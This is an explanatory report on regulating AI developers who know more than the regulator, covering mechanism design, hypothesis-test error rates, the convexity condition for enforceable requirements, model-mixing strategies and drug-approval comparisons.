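# Incentive-aware AI regulation: designing requirements and tests when the developer knows more than the regulator

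## What the regulator must decide and what only the developer knows

Incentive-aware AI regulation designs rules on the assumption that the developer of an AI model gains from approval and knows more than the regulator. A developer usually knows, or can find out, whether its model meets a requirement. The regulator sees only a sample of the model's behavior, and a bad model can do well on a sample by luck. Roland Fryer's *The Economics of Regulating AI* describes the basic difficulty as asymmetric information, in which a regulator often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and the developer knows this and acts on it.

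The approach is to choose requirements, tests, fees and penalties so that a developer with a non-compliant model loses money by applying, while one with a compliant model still gains. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) call the ideal result a "perfect market outcome", in which every non-compliant developer stays out of the market and every compliant one enters.

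### The players and the order of moves

The basic model has two players, a regulator and a developer, who move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces the mechanism, meaning the full set of rules: the requirement, the tests, and what follows from each possible result.
2. The developer, who knows its own model, decides whether to apply.
3. If it applies, it pays the entry cost and the tests take place.
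4. The rules turn the results into a consequence, such as approval, refusal or a limit on what the developer may earn.

The entry cost, C, covers fees and testing, and the developer does not get it back if the model fails. The prize, R, is the most a developer can earn from approval, and it has to exceed C or nobody would apply. α is the probability that a non-compliant model passes. A developer that stays out earns nothing, so it applies only when it expects to earn more than C. When C is low and R is high, developers with non-compliant models will therefore apply in the hope of passing unless α is small.

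The regulator has to set its decision rule first and then stick to it. In the model in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), the regulator commits to a published rule, and the applicant spends the full cost of a trial before any data exist. If the regulator could change the rule after seeing the data, the applicant could not work out in advance whether a trial was worth its cost. A related problem, which economists call the ratchet effect, arises when firms face a series of short-term contracts. *Market power and regulation* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014) explains that a firm that expects tougher terms after a profitable period will work less hard during that period.

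### What the developer knows

According to Singh and colleagues, a developer's private information includes its choice of datasets, model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training procedure. They note that trade-secret protection often keeps such material from regulators. A developer also holds its internal test results and records of failed attempts. Suppose it builds eight versions of a model and submits the only one that scored above the pass mark in its own tests. The developer knows that luck may explain part of that score, but a regulator who sees only the submitted version cannot correct for it.

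Public disclosure has not closed the information gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with companies most opaque about training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and impact of their models after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports, for example, that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5. The 2025 index added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages cover different companies and indicators. The index also measures only what companies publish, and a regulator with legal powers may obtain more.

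The mathematical theory represents all this private knowledge as one object, the developer's type. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator can query the model but cannot look inside it, and they define the type as the probability distribution of the test results the model would produce. In an invented example used for the rest of this section, a regulator requires a medical chatbot to get fewer than 10% of a defined population of questions wrong. If the test marks each answer right or wrong, the chatbot's type is its true error rate. Training data and weights matter to the regulator only because they help the developer know that rate.

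The basic theory also assumes that the developer knows its type exactly, but AI developers are often surprised by their own models. Tetenov relaxes this assumption by considering applicants who are unsure of their product's quality. He finds that when the test result follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a standard hypothesis test still best protects the regulator against the worst case.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

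Private information comes in two forms, and Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, his Nobel lecture, sets them side by side for regulated firms such as power or telephone companies. He writes a firm's cost as

cost = f(β, e, q) + ε

where β is an efficiency level that only the firm knows, e is the effort it puts into cutting costs, q is its output and ε is chance. The regulator observes the cost but neither β nor e. It therefore cannot tell a firm that worked hard from a firm that was lucky in its circumstances.

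Hidden knowledge (β in the formula) produces what economists call adverse selection, in which the wrong parties come forward because the other side cannot tell them from the right ones. In the chatbot example, a developer has a finished model with a 12% error rate in internal tests. The regulator does not know this, and the developer must decide whether to apply anyway.

Hidden action (e in the formula) produces moral hazard, where a party puts in too little effort because nobody can see how hard it works. Here the developer is still building the chatbot and deciding whether to spend two more months correcting errors in the training data. The regulator will see the test score, which depends partly on that work and partly on chance.

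The core papers on testing deal mainly with hidden knowledge. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) state in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* that their model has no hidden action that affects the outcome, and Singh and colleagues treat the developer's type as fixed when it decides whether to enter. Their results therefore predict which developers will apply, and are only indirectly relevant to repairs. A developer shut out by a 12% error rate has reason to fix the chatbot if the repair costs less than the profit it could then expect from entering.

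### Mechanisms and the conditions they must meet

The economist Leonid Hurwicz began the general theory of such rules. He defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In AI regulation, the message may be an application or the choice of one license from a menu. Each license sets how much the developer may earn for each possible test result.

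A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting its private information truthfully. It satisfies the participation constraint if nobody is worse off taking part than staying away. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole satisfied both conditions with a menu of contracts for monopolies whose costs the regulator does not know. One contract reimburses most of the firm's costs, and another reimburses little but pays a higher price for the service. A firm that can cut its costs picks the higher price and keeps what it saves, while a firm whose costs are hard to cut picks the reimbursement, so the regulator learns which kind of firm it is dealing with from the choice.

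Their model requires every type of firm to participate, since the government wants the service whoever supplies it. AI regulation needs participation to be worthwhile for compliant developers and worthless for the rest. Write π(Z) for what a license π lets the developer earn when the evidence is Z, and E_P for the average over the results that a model of type P would produce. Singh and colleagues then impose two conditions:

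- **Deterrence condition:** for every non-compliant type P and every license π on offer, E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C.
- **Participation condition:** for every compliant type P, at least one license on offer has E_P[π(Z)] > C.

Singh and colleagues call these conditions obedience and feasibility. Both concern averages that the developer calculates before the tests, so a non-compliant developer that applies anyway may still get lucky and profit. The conditions don't physically block a release. They also assume that the developer calculates and cares about its average profit. Bates and colleagues show that non-compliant developers are still deterred if they dislike risk, though risk aversion may also keep some compliant developers away. The guarantee doesn't cover a start-up close to bankruptcy that would accept an expected loss for a chance of survival.

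The range of possible rule books is enormous, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. Under this principle, any outcome a mechanism can achieve can also be achieved by a direct mechanism, in which each participant simply states its type and has no reason to lie. Suppose that under some complicated set of forms and licensing tracks, a developer of type t does best by sending the message m(t). The regulator can replace this system by asking each developer for its type and promising to treat the answer t exactly as the old rules treated m(t). A developer of type t that falsely answers t′ would then get what it would have got by sending m(t′) under the old rules, which was no better for it than sending m(t), so it has no reason to lie.

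The revelation principle is useful mainly for ruling out regulatory designs. If no direct mechanism, meaning one that asks developers to report what they know, keeps non-compliant developers out and compliant ones in, then no arrangement of forms, tracks and menus can either. The principle is not a proposal that regulators just ask developers whether their models are safe.

### The burden of proof and the two kinds of error

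A hypothesis test starts with an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. Singh and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the model is non-compliant. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because weak or ambiguous evidence leaves the model unapproved.

In the chatbot example, the regulator's starting assumption greatly changes how often a non-compliant chatbot passes. Suppose the test has 100 questions. If the regulator starts by assuming the chatbot complies, and wants to keep the chance of wrongly refusing a compliant one below 5%, it can refuse only chatbots with 16 or more wrong answers. A chatbot with a true error rate of 15%, far over the limit, would then pass 57% of the time. If the regulator starts by assuming non-compliance and allows at most five wrong answers, the same chatbot would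 pass less than once in 500 attempts.

Either way, the regulator can make two mistakes. The percentages below come from an illustrative drug trial in Bates and colleagues, with "effective" changed to "compliant".

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-compliant model** | False approval: 5% (this is α) | Correct refusal: 95% |
| **Compliant model** | Correct approval: 80% (the test's power) | False refusal: 20% |

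A compliant model whose developer never submits it also counts as a false refusal, although it leaves no trace in the test records.

With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter pass mark makes false approval less likely and false refusal more likely. The next table shows this trade-off for the chatbot. False approval is calculated for a chatbot that errs on exactly 10% of questions, the hardest non-compliant case to catch, and false refusal for one that errs on 5%.

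| Questions asked | Wrong answers allowed | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.8% | 38.4% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 56.4% |
| 400 | 29 | 3.6% | 1.9% |

With a 100-question test, a regulator that wants α near 2% must turn away more than half of the chatbots that err at half the permitted rate. With 400 questions, both error rates fall below 4%, because chance matters less in a larger sample. The extra questions and the experts who mark the answers cost money, and if the developer pays, C rises.

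Conventional practice fixes α first, often at 5%, and only then tries to reduce false refusals. Tetenov points out that this order is hard to defend if the supply of proposals is fixed. Under one common way of scoring losses, a 5% test suits a regulator that considers one false approval as bad as 19 false refusals. If losses grow with the size of the mistake, the same test requires a ratio of 102 to 1. He defends strict tests by arguing that the supply is not fixed. Anyone can produce bad proposals in almost unlimited numbers, and people would submit more of them if the test were lenient.

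In an example from Bates and colleagues, there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and all of them go to trial under the 5% and 80% test above. On average, one ineffective drug passes for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs do not work, even though the test performs as designed. If the companies with ineffective drugs had not applied, every approved drug would have worked, so the regulator has to consider who applies as well as how accurately it tests.

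### Where the idea came from

Economists have studied how to regulate firms with private information since at least 1945, when Ronald Coase pointed out that a government cannot tell from prices whether a subsidized monopoly is worth its subsidy. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the modern approach began in 1982, when David Baron and Roger Myerson derived the best regulation of a firm without first restricting the form the rules could take. In 1986, Laffont and Tirole added effort that the regulator cannot observe. In their model, the regulator observes the firm's realized cost and can base its payment to the firm on that cost.

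An agency that approves drugs or AI models must judge quality from noisy data and often can only say yes or no. Tetenov studied this case in a 2012 seminar, *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, and later in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016). The 2016 paper shows that a regulator can screen out applicants who know their product is bad by setting the test's significance level at the cost of a trial divided by the applicant's profit from approval. Tetenov puts that level at around 15% for an average late-stage (Phase III) drug trial, well above the customary 5%. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus later extended this reasoning to studies that test several hypotheses at once in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*.

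In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Bates and colleagues replaced the single pass mark with a menu of licenses that can let applicants earn more when their evidence is stronger. The regulator doesn't need to estimate how many applicants are bad. Singh and colleagues applied the framework to AI in 2026, where the requirement may concern fairness or robustness and a developer can blend several models into one service. They proved that for some requirements, no mechanism can meet both the deterrence and the participation condition.

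## Writing a requirement that test results can enforce

Whether any mechanism can meet both the deterrence and participation conditions depends on how the regulator words the requirement. In a paper posted in March 2026 and revised that July, Singh and colleagues proved that both conditions can hold only if blending non-compliant models never produces a compliant one. Rules that set a minimum for each of several criteria usually allow such a blend to comply.

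Suppose a medical chatbot must answer more than 80% of questions correctly for each of two patient groups, A and B. Model 1 scores 95% on group A and 70% on group B, while model 2 scores 70% on A and 95% on B, so neither complies. A developer that owns both can send each question to one of them at random, with equal probability. The combined service scores 82.5% on both groups, so it complies even though neither model has improved.

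### Mixtures and convex sets

A single test question has four possible results. The table gives their probabilities for each model and for the random service, assuming half the questions concern each group.

| Result | Model 1 | Model 2 | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, right | 47.5% | 35% | 41.25% |
| Group A, wrong | 2.5% | 15% | 8.75% |
| Group B, right | 35% | 47.5% | 41.25% |
| Group B, wrong | 15% | 2.5% | 8.75% |

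Each number in the last column is the average of the two before it. Statisticians call such a weighted average of distributions a mixture. If the developer sends a share λ of questions to a model of type P₁ and the rest to a model of type P₂, the type of the service is

P_λ = λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. On a diagram, a straight line between any two points of a convex set stays in the set, so a disc is convex and an L-shape is not. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, which is the set plus all mixtures of its members. A set is closed if it includes its boundary.

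Singh and colleagues prove that a mechanism meeting both conditions exists if and only if the non-compliant types form a closed, convex set. Such a set of distributions is called a credal set in imprecise probability, the branch of statistics that works with sets of distributions when the data don't single out one.

### Why the set must be closed and convex

Take any menu of licenses, and write V(P) for the most that a developer of type P can expect to earn by choosing from it:

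V(P) = the maximum of E_P[π(Z)] over all licenses π on the menu

For a single license, expected earnings are the payments for each result weighted by the probabilities of the results. Mixing two distributions therefore mixes the expected earnings in the same proportions:

E_{P_λ}[π(Z)] = λE_{P₁}[π(Z)] + (1 − λ)E_{P₂}[π(Z)]

Suppose the entry cost C is $1 million. If a license has an expected value of $0.9 million for model 1 and $1 million for model 2, its expected value for the even mix is $0.95 million. If every license on the menu has an expected value of at most C for both models, the same is true for the mix. V(P), the highest expected value of any license on the menu for type P, is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so the types with V(P) ≤ C form a convex set.

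The types whose expected earnings from a license are at most C also form a closed set. If a sequence of these types approaches P, then P's expected earnings are also at most C, because expected earnings change continuously with the probabilities.

If the menu meets both the deterrence and participation conditions, the non-compliant types are exactly those with V(P) ≤ C. As shown above, the set of these types is closed and convex.

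The two-group rule therefore fails, because any menu that deters models 1 and 2 also deters their mix, which complies with the rule as written. Such a menu also deters an honest developer with a single model that scores 82.5% on both groups, since that model has the same distribution of results as the mix.

Closedness matters mostly for how limits are worded, and the practical difference is negligible. Under a rule of "fewer than 10% wrong", a chatbot that gets exactly 10% wrong is non-compliant, so the non-compliant set includes its boundary. Under "at most 10% wrong", that chatbot complies, but no license can reward it while deterring every chatbot that errs slightly more often.

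### Why a closed, convex set is enough

The proof in the other direction builds a license for each compliant type. Let Q be a compliant type. The set of non-compliant types is closed and convex and does not contain Q, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can divide Q from that set. This means that each test result z can be given a score h(z) so that the average score is higher under Q than under any non-compliant type. If μ₀ is the highest average score that a non-compliant type can reach, then E_Q[h(Z)] > μ₀.

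The regulator can rescale this score into a license:

π_Q(z) = C + a(h(z) − μ₀)

Here a is a positive number small enough to keep every payment between zero and the prize R. A non-compliant developer expects at most C from the license, because its average score is at most μ₀. The developer of type Q expects C + a(E_Q[h(Z)] − μ₀), which is more than C. The regulator then offers a menu of such licenses, one for every compliant type. Adding licenses does not weaken deterrence, because no non-compliant developer can expect to profit from any of them.

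Take the earlier requirement that a chatbot get fewer than 10% of questions wrong, with C at $1 million, R at $20 million and a test of one question. The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so μ₀ is 0.9. If the regulator sets a at $1 million, the license pays $1.1 million for a right answer and $0.1 million for a wrong one. A developer whose chatbot errs 5% of the time expects $1.05 million, so applying gains it $50,000 on average. A developer whose chatbot errs 12% of the time expects $0.98 million and loses $20,000 on average.

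The theorem guarantees that compliant developers gain something, but the gain may be small. A gain of $50,000 on a fee of $1 million would not attract many applicants, and no regulator would license a chatbot based on one answer. Using more test questions can make the gain much larger.

The theorem closely resembles a result in classical statistics. A license divided by R lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a test that approves the model with that probability. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, trace the question of when a useful test exists to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, whose answer Charles Kraft published in 1955. For most ordinary problems, a test can approve every compliant type more often than any non-compliant one if and only if a gap separates the convex hulls of the two sets. The size of the gap limits how far the test's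 power can exceed its false approval rate. Larsson and colleagues extend the result to all cases by defining the gap more carefully. The two-group example has no gap because the mix lies inside the hull of the non-compliant types. Singh and colleagues require slightly less than a single test of this kind, since a menu can offer each compliant type its own license.

### Averages, checklists and worst-group rules

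Many requirements compare a metric r(P) with a threshold τ, and a model complies if r(P) > τ. Singh and colleagues prove that such a requirement is enforceable at every possible threshold if and only if r is quasi-convex and lower semi-continuous. Quasi-convexity means that a mix never scores above the better of its components:

r(λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂) ≤ max{r(P₁), r(P₂)}

Lower semi-continuity is the condition that makes the non-compliant set closed at every threshold. The proof of quasi-convexity takes two types and sets the threshold at the higher of their scores. Both types are then non-compliant, so their mix must be too, which means it scores no higher than that threshold. A metric that violates the condition may still work at particular thresholds.

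A requirement on an average always satisfies this condition. If two models score 70% and 78% on average, any mix of them scores between those figures, so it cannot exceed 80%. The same applies to average cost, average harm or the share of answers that contain a given kind of error. Accuracy on one group counts as an average in this sense only if the regulator fixes the share of test questions that concern the group.

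A model fails a checklist by failing any one item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets that fail each item. A union of convex sets is often not convex. When it isn't, blending models that fail different items can produce a service that passes every item. The table applies the condition to some common kinds of rule.

| A model complies if... | Is the non-compliant set convex? | Effect of mixing |
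|---|---|---|
| overall accuracy is above 80% | Yes | The mix scores between its components |
| accuracy is above 80% for group A or for group B | Yes | Models that fail on both groups still fail on both when mixed |
| accuracy is above 80% for group A and for group B | No | Models with opposite weaknesses can pass together |
| the lowest accuracy for any group is above 80% | No | This is the same rule in other words |
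| the approval rates for A and B differ by less than 5 points | No | A model that favors A can cancel out one that favors B |
| the approval rate for B is less than 5 points below that for A | Yes | Models that disadvantage B by 5 points or more still do so when mixed |

Singh and colleagues contradict themselves about worst-group rules. In the main text, they list worst-case performance across subgroups among the metrics that satisfy the condition, but in their closing statement on broader impact, they say that a requirement on worst-case subgroup accuracy violates it. The closing statement is correct. In the example, the lower of the two accuracies is 70% for each model and 82.5% for the mix, but under quasi-convexity the mix could score at most 70%.

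The result is awkward for AI regulation, because minimum standards for each group, hazard or task are among the most natural rules. They protect people who would be overlooked in an average. An "or" rule is mathematically well behaved but would let a developer neglect one group entirely.

### A simulation with three prohibited distributions

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test that has three possible results. The regulator prohibits three distributions:

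- P₁ = (0.35, 0.35, 0.30)
- P₂ = (0.35, 0.30, 0.35)
- P₃ = (0.30, 0.35, 0.35)

A strategic developer picks one of the three prohibited distributions at random with equal probability, so each result occurs one third of the time. The simulation compares two regulators over 30 runs. The naive regulator bases the license on how much more likely the evidence is under the developer's distribution than under the prohibited distribution that best fits the evidence. It ends up granting a license because the developer's mix differs from each of the three. The other regulator compares the evidence with every possible mix of the three (their convex hull), which includes the developer's mix, so the developer has no reason to apply.

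The differences between these distributions are small. The mix gives any single result a probability of 33.3%, while the prohibited distribution that best fits that result gives it 35%, so one result can never favor the mix. Only a long series can, because none of the three prohibited distributions fits all the results well. A short calculation with the published distributions suggests that it typically takes well over a thousand results before the evidence favors the mix by 20 to 1.

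Singh and colleagues describe the regulator's difficulty as an internal inconsistency, by analogy with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose stated probabilities are inconsistent. The regulator contradicts its own requirement if it rejects the mix, but if it accepts the mix, they argue, it cannot design a license that only compliant developers would buy.

### The remedies and their cost to compliant developers

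One remedy is to prohibit the whole convex hull of the original prohibited set. This makes deterrence no harder, because every license that deters the original set already deters its mixtures. It does disadvantage developers whose models comply with the original rule but lie inside the hull.

In the two-group example, the best non-compliant models score 100% on one group and exactly 80% on the other. Mixtures of these can reach any pair of scores above 80% that averages 90%, so prohibiting the hull means requiring an average above 90%. Any model that meets this new limit also meets the old one, because a model that scores 80% or less on one group cannot average more than 90%. But the new rule also prohibits some models that the old one allowed, such as one that scores 89% on both groups. If the two accuracies are plotted as the axes of a square, the new rule excludes exactly half the area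 that the old rule allowed.

The problem is worse for longer checklists. With ten equally weighted groups and a minimum of 80% for each, the hull contains every model whose average is 98% or less. A chatbot scoring 97% for every group would have to stay out of the market, even though it exceeds the original minimum by 17 points.

The other remedy is to regulate a substitute metric that satisfies the condition. A requirement that overall accuracy exceed 80% is enforceable, but models 1 and 2 both average 82.5%, so the regulator would approve the models that the original rule was meant to exclude. Raising the threshold to 90% would exclude them but bring back the drawback of prohibiting the hull. The regulator could instead set a minimum only for the group it worries about most, and accept that developers may neglect the other group.

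In their fairness experiment, Singh and colleagues replace the gap between two groups' approval rates with the average absolute difference between paired individual decisions, E|Y₀ − Y₁|, where each Y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. This is an ordinary average and is never smaller than the gap, so a limit on it deters the developers of every model with too large a gap. They acknowledge that the limit may also shut out some models that only just comply.

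The loss can be much greater when the limit is strict. Consider a model that approves half the applicants in each group. Its gap is zero, but if the paired decisions are independent, they differ half the time, so the substitute is 0.5 and the model would fail under a limit of 0.1. With independent decisions and equal approval rates for both groups, only models that approve fewer than about 5% or more than about 95% of applicants would pass.

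If a developer can sell to each group separately, the regulator could also split the requirement into separate licenses for serving group A and group B. Each license would depend on one average and so satisfy the theorem. Model 1 could then serve group A, but group B might have no service, and discrimination law may forbid the split.

### What changes with many independent results

Singh and colleagues' impossibility result depends on expected earnings being linear in the evidence distribution, meaning that the expected earnings of a mix of distributions are the average of its components' expected earnings. This holds when the license depends on a single result, but not when it depends on several independent results, because their probabilities multiply.

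In an extreme example from Larsson and colleagues, one device always produces the same number between 0 and 1, which outsiders don't know, and another produces a fresh random number each time. An outsider can't tell from one output which device is in use, because the number could have come from either. Two outputs are enough, since only the random device produces different ones.

The effect of mixing two models therefore depends on how often the developer randomizes. If it tosses a coin once and submits the chosen model for the entire test, the expected license is still the average of the two models' expected licenses, and deterrence holds. If it tosses a coin for every question, the results are independent draws from the mixed distribution P_λ, and with a large enough test the regulator can distinguish them from results produced by either model alone.

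The following derivation is original to this report. Singh and colleagues extend their licenses to many independent results, but they keep the convexity condition and do not consider this possibility.

Suppose the regulator tests each group with n questions and grants the full prize R only if the model passes both tests. It sets each pass mark so that a model with exactly 80% accuracy on that group passes with probability at most C/R. A model that fails the requirement has an accuracy of 80% or less on at least one group. Its chance of passing both tests cannot exceed its chance of passing the one for that group, so

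expected earnings ≤ R × C/R = C

The developer of any such model is deterred, however accurate the model is on the other group. Statisticians call this design an intersection–union test. It needs no adjustment for the number of criteria, because failing any one criterion caps the chance of approval.

The mix is 82.5% accurate on each group. Its chance of passing both tests is the square of its chance of passing one. Both chances rise toward 100% as n grows. The next table keeps C at $1 million and R at $20 million, so each test allows a false approval rate of at most 5%. The probabilities are close approximations.

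| Questions per group | Right answers needed in each group | Highest chance of approval for a non-compliant model | Chance of approval for the mix | Expected profit for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 4.7% | 2% | −$0.6 million |
| 250 | 211 | 4.6% | 6% | $0.2 million |
| 1,000 | 822 | 4.3% | 38% | $6.6 million |
| 2,000 | 1,630 | 4.9% | 78% | $14.7 million |
| 3,000 | 2,437 | 4.7% | 93% | $17.7 million |

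With 100 questions per group, a developer would not apply with either the mix or the honest model that matches it. With about 250 or more, applying becomes worthwhile, but every non-compliant developer still expects a loss. In practice, the extra questions will raise C, which reduces the profit but also permits a slightly more lenient pass mark.

This test never satisfies the participation condition completely, because models just above the limit are too hard to tell from models just below it. A model that is equally accurate for both groups needs about 83.6% accuracy before its developer would apply if the test has 100 questions per group, and about 80.7% if it has 3,000. Longer checklists also reduce a compliant model's chance of passing, since it must pass every item. With ten groups and 3,000 questions for each, a model with 82.5% accuracy throughout would pass about 71% of the time.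 If the regulator prohibited the hull instead, the same model could not enter however many questions it answered.

### Two results are enough in principle

Research on eliciting forecasts suggests that even a few observations, rather than one, expand the set of facts about a distribution that a payment rule can induce someone to report truthfully. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that with one observation, the distributions that share an answer must form a convex set, which rules out asking for the variance, a measure of how widely results spread. With two independent observations y₁ and y₂, the average of ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the variance, so a payment rule based on it can elicit the variance. More generally, one observation allows only flat boundaries between answers, while m observations allow boundaries given by almost any polynomial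 of degree m.

The same idea gives a stronger result about licenses, which is also the author's own. If the test has a finite number of possible results, two independent results are enough to meet both conditions for any closed non-compliant set, convex or not.

Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of result z under types P and Q, where Q is compliant, and let δ be the distance from Q to the nearest non-compliant type, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in probability. The regulator offers the license

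π_Q(z₁, z₂) = C + a[δ² − Σq(z)² + q(z₁) + q(z₂) − 1{z₁ = z₂}]

where the last term is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise, and a is again small enough to keep payments between 0 and R. Two independent results from type P match with probability Σp(z)², so the expected value of the license is

C + a[δ² − Σ(p(z) − q(z))²]

A non-compliant type is at least δ from Q, so its developer expects no more than C. The developer of type Q expects C + aδ², which is more than C. Offering one such license for each compliant type satisfies both conditions exactly.

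The gain is tiny, however. For the mix in the two-group example, δ² is 0.0003125, and the largest possible gain from this license is about $265 on an entry cost of $1 million. The convexity theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to how much testing a regulator needs than as an absolute barrier. The regulator can use average results to reward compliance if the non-compliant set is convex, but otherwise needs enough independent results to detect features that averages miss.

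The independence assumption also fails if a developer switches between models in a pattern or lets the choice depend on earlier questions. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) describes this broader kind of blending, called a fork-convex combination, in which the switch can happen partway through a series and the proportions can depend on what has happened so far. A developer that alternated between models 1 and 2 would pass the two-group test about as often as one that chose between them at random, so the test cannot distinguish the two kinds of blending. This is harmless if the regulator is content with a service that averages 82.5% for each group.

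Some ways of using many results do not avoid the convexity problem. Singh and colleagues' betting licenses, explained in the section on menus, update a running score after each result so that the score is not expected to rise for any prohibited model. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that scores of this kind have no power against fork-convex combinations of the prohibited distributions. If the score is not expected to rise on the next question for either model 1 or model 2, it is not expected to rise when a coin flip chooses between them. A single betting score designed to deter both models will therefore exclude the mix, however long the test lasts. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a separate score for each group and basing the license on the lower one. If a model fails on group A, the lower score is at most the group A score, so its developer still expects no more than C.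 For the mix, both scores tend to rise.

In the three-distribution simulation, the naive regulator divides the likelihood of the evidence under the developer's distribution by the largest of the three prohibited likelihoods. A developer whose model has distribution P₁ would do at least as well if the regulator divided by the likelihood under P₁, and that ratio has an expected value of exactly 1. If the license pays C times the ratio, each of the three prohibited types expects at most C and is deterred. The naive regulator has therefore enforced the requirement as written, and the developer has gamed it only if the regulator also wanted to keep the mix out.

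### Should a randomized service count as compliant?

Whether to keep the mix out depends on the purpose of the requirement. There is a reasonable case for accepting it, because a patient from either group has an 82.5% chance of getting a correct answer from the mixed chatbot, the same as from a single model of that accuracy. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defend random ensembles of classifiers on similar grounds. They point out that one classifier may replace many human decision-makers, which reduces diversity, and show that an ensemble of unfair classifiers can still achieve fair outcomes. An ensemble can also offer a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a single classifier.

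A developer often has a better option than randomizing. If it can tell which group a question concerns, it can send group A's questions to model 1 and group B's to model 2, and score 95% on both. Users are better off, and the service clearly meets the rule. Randomizing is attractive mainly when the developer cannot identify the group, or when the law forbids treating groups differently.

The case for accepting a mix is much weaker when users can try again. Suppose the requirement is to refuse dangerous requests, and model 1 always refuses a certain request that model 2 always answers. A service that picks between them at random refuses it half the time, so someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. When users can retry, the mix has the weaknesses of both models, and a test that asks each question once will greatly understate the danger. The regulator could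 count a request as refused only if the service refuses it every time in several attempts.

How long each random choice lasts also matters. A developer could assign each user at random to one of the two chatbots permanently. Accuracy across all users would still be 82.5% for each group, but half the patients in group B would always get the model that is wrong 30% of the time. Tests that use a new account for each question would miss this, but asking many questions from each account would reveal it, for the same reason that two outputs expose the random device.

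A regulator that sets minimum standards for several groups or hazards therefore has to specify whether they apply to the service on average, to each user, or to each model inside the service. Standards for each model are the hardest to enforce from outside. If the service picks a model anew for every question and nobody repeats a question, its results can be identical to those of a single model with the same average accuracy, and the regulator would have to inspect the models inside to tell the difference.

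## Setting the entry cost, the prize and the pass mark

Once a requirement is written, the regulator still has to decide how much applying costs, how much approval is worth and how strict the test is. A developer that knows its model is non-compliant pays the entry cost C for certain and wins the prize R with probability α, so it expects a profit of αR − C. It stays out only if

αR ≤ C, which means α ≤ C/R

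A developer with a compliant model applies only if power × R is more than C. The ratio C/R therefore has to be at least α but below the power.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the rule with the drug trial described earlier, which costs $10 million and has a 5% false approval rate and 80% power. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug earns $5 million on average from approval. After paying for the trial, it expects to lose $5 million, so it stays out. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million, which is why 56% of approved drugs in the earlier example did not work. Cutting the false approval rate to 0.5% would keep the company out again, because its average earnings from approval would fall back to $5 million, less than the cost of the trial.

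A test can also be stricter than deterrence requires. If the prize is only five times the entry cost, α can be as high as 20%. In another of Bates and colleagues' examples, an effective drug's result averages one standard deviation above a placebo's. The drug passes about 56% of the time when α is 20%, but only 26% of the time at the customary 5%. Singh and colleagues simulate an extreme version with C/R at 0.15. When the test is very strict, its power falls below 15% and even developers with compliant models stay away.

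### Evidence from US drug approval

Bates and colleagues apply the rule to three simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assume that late-stage trials cost $50 million in total and calculate what a company would expect to gain by testing a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit, $1 billion prize | $10 billion prize | $100 billion prize |
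|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter pass mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The two-trial standard deters companies from seeking approval for placebos unless approval is worth more than $80 billion. The most lenient standard stops deterring them when approval is worth about $1 billion, a typical value for a new drug. Bates and colleagues describe that standard as looser than normal FDA practice, but they note that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

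The table doesn't show that companies actually test placebos. It leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with weak evidence, all of which make bluffing less attractive. Companies also rarely know for certain that a drug doesn't work.

The limit on α depends heavily on what counts as the entry cost. Published estimates of the cost of late-stage trials run from about $20 million to nearly $300 million. Bates and colleagues chose a low figure, $50 million, because a company that is bluffing would run the cheapest trial it could. For a drug worth $10 billion, that gives a limit of 0.5%. A later study of risk-averse companies uses $200 million, which gives 2%. Counting the full cost of developing a typical cancer drug, about $650 million, gives 6.5%.

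The narrow figure is the right one for deterrence because it leaves out money already spent. A company that has spent $600 million on a drug and then learns that it doesn't work can't get the money back, so only the cost of the trial still affects its decision. Likewise, once an AI model is trained, the cost of training doesn't discourage the developer from submitting it. For the same reason, R should include only the profit that approval adds.

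### Fees, bonds and the size of the test

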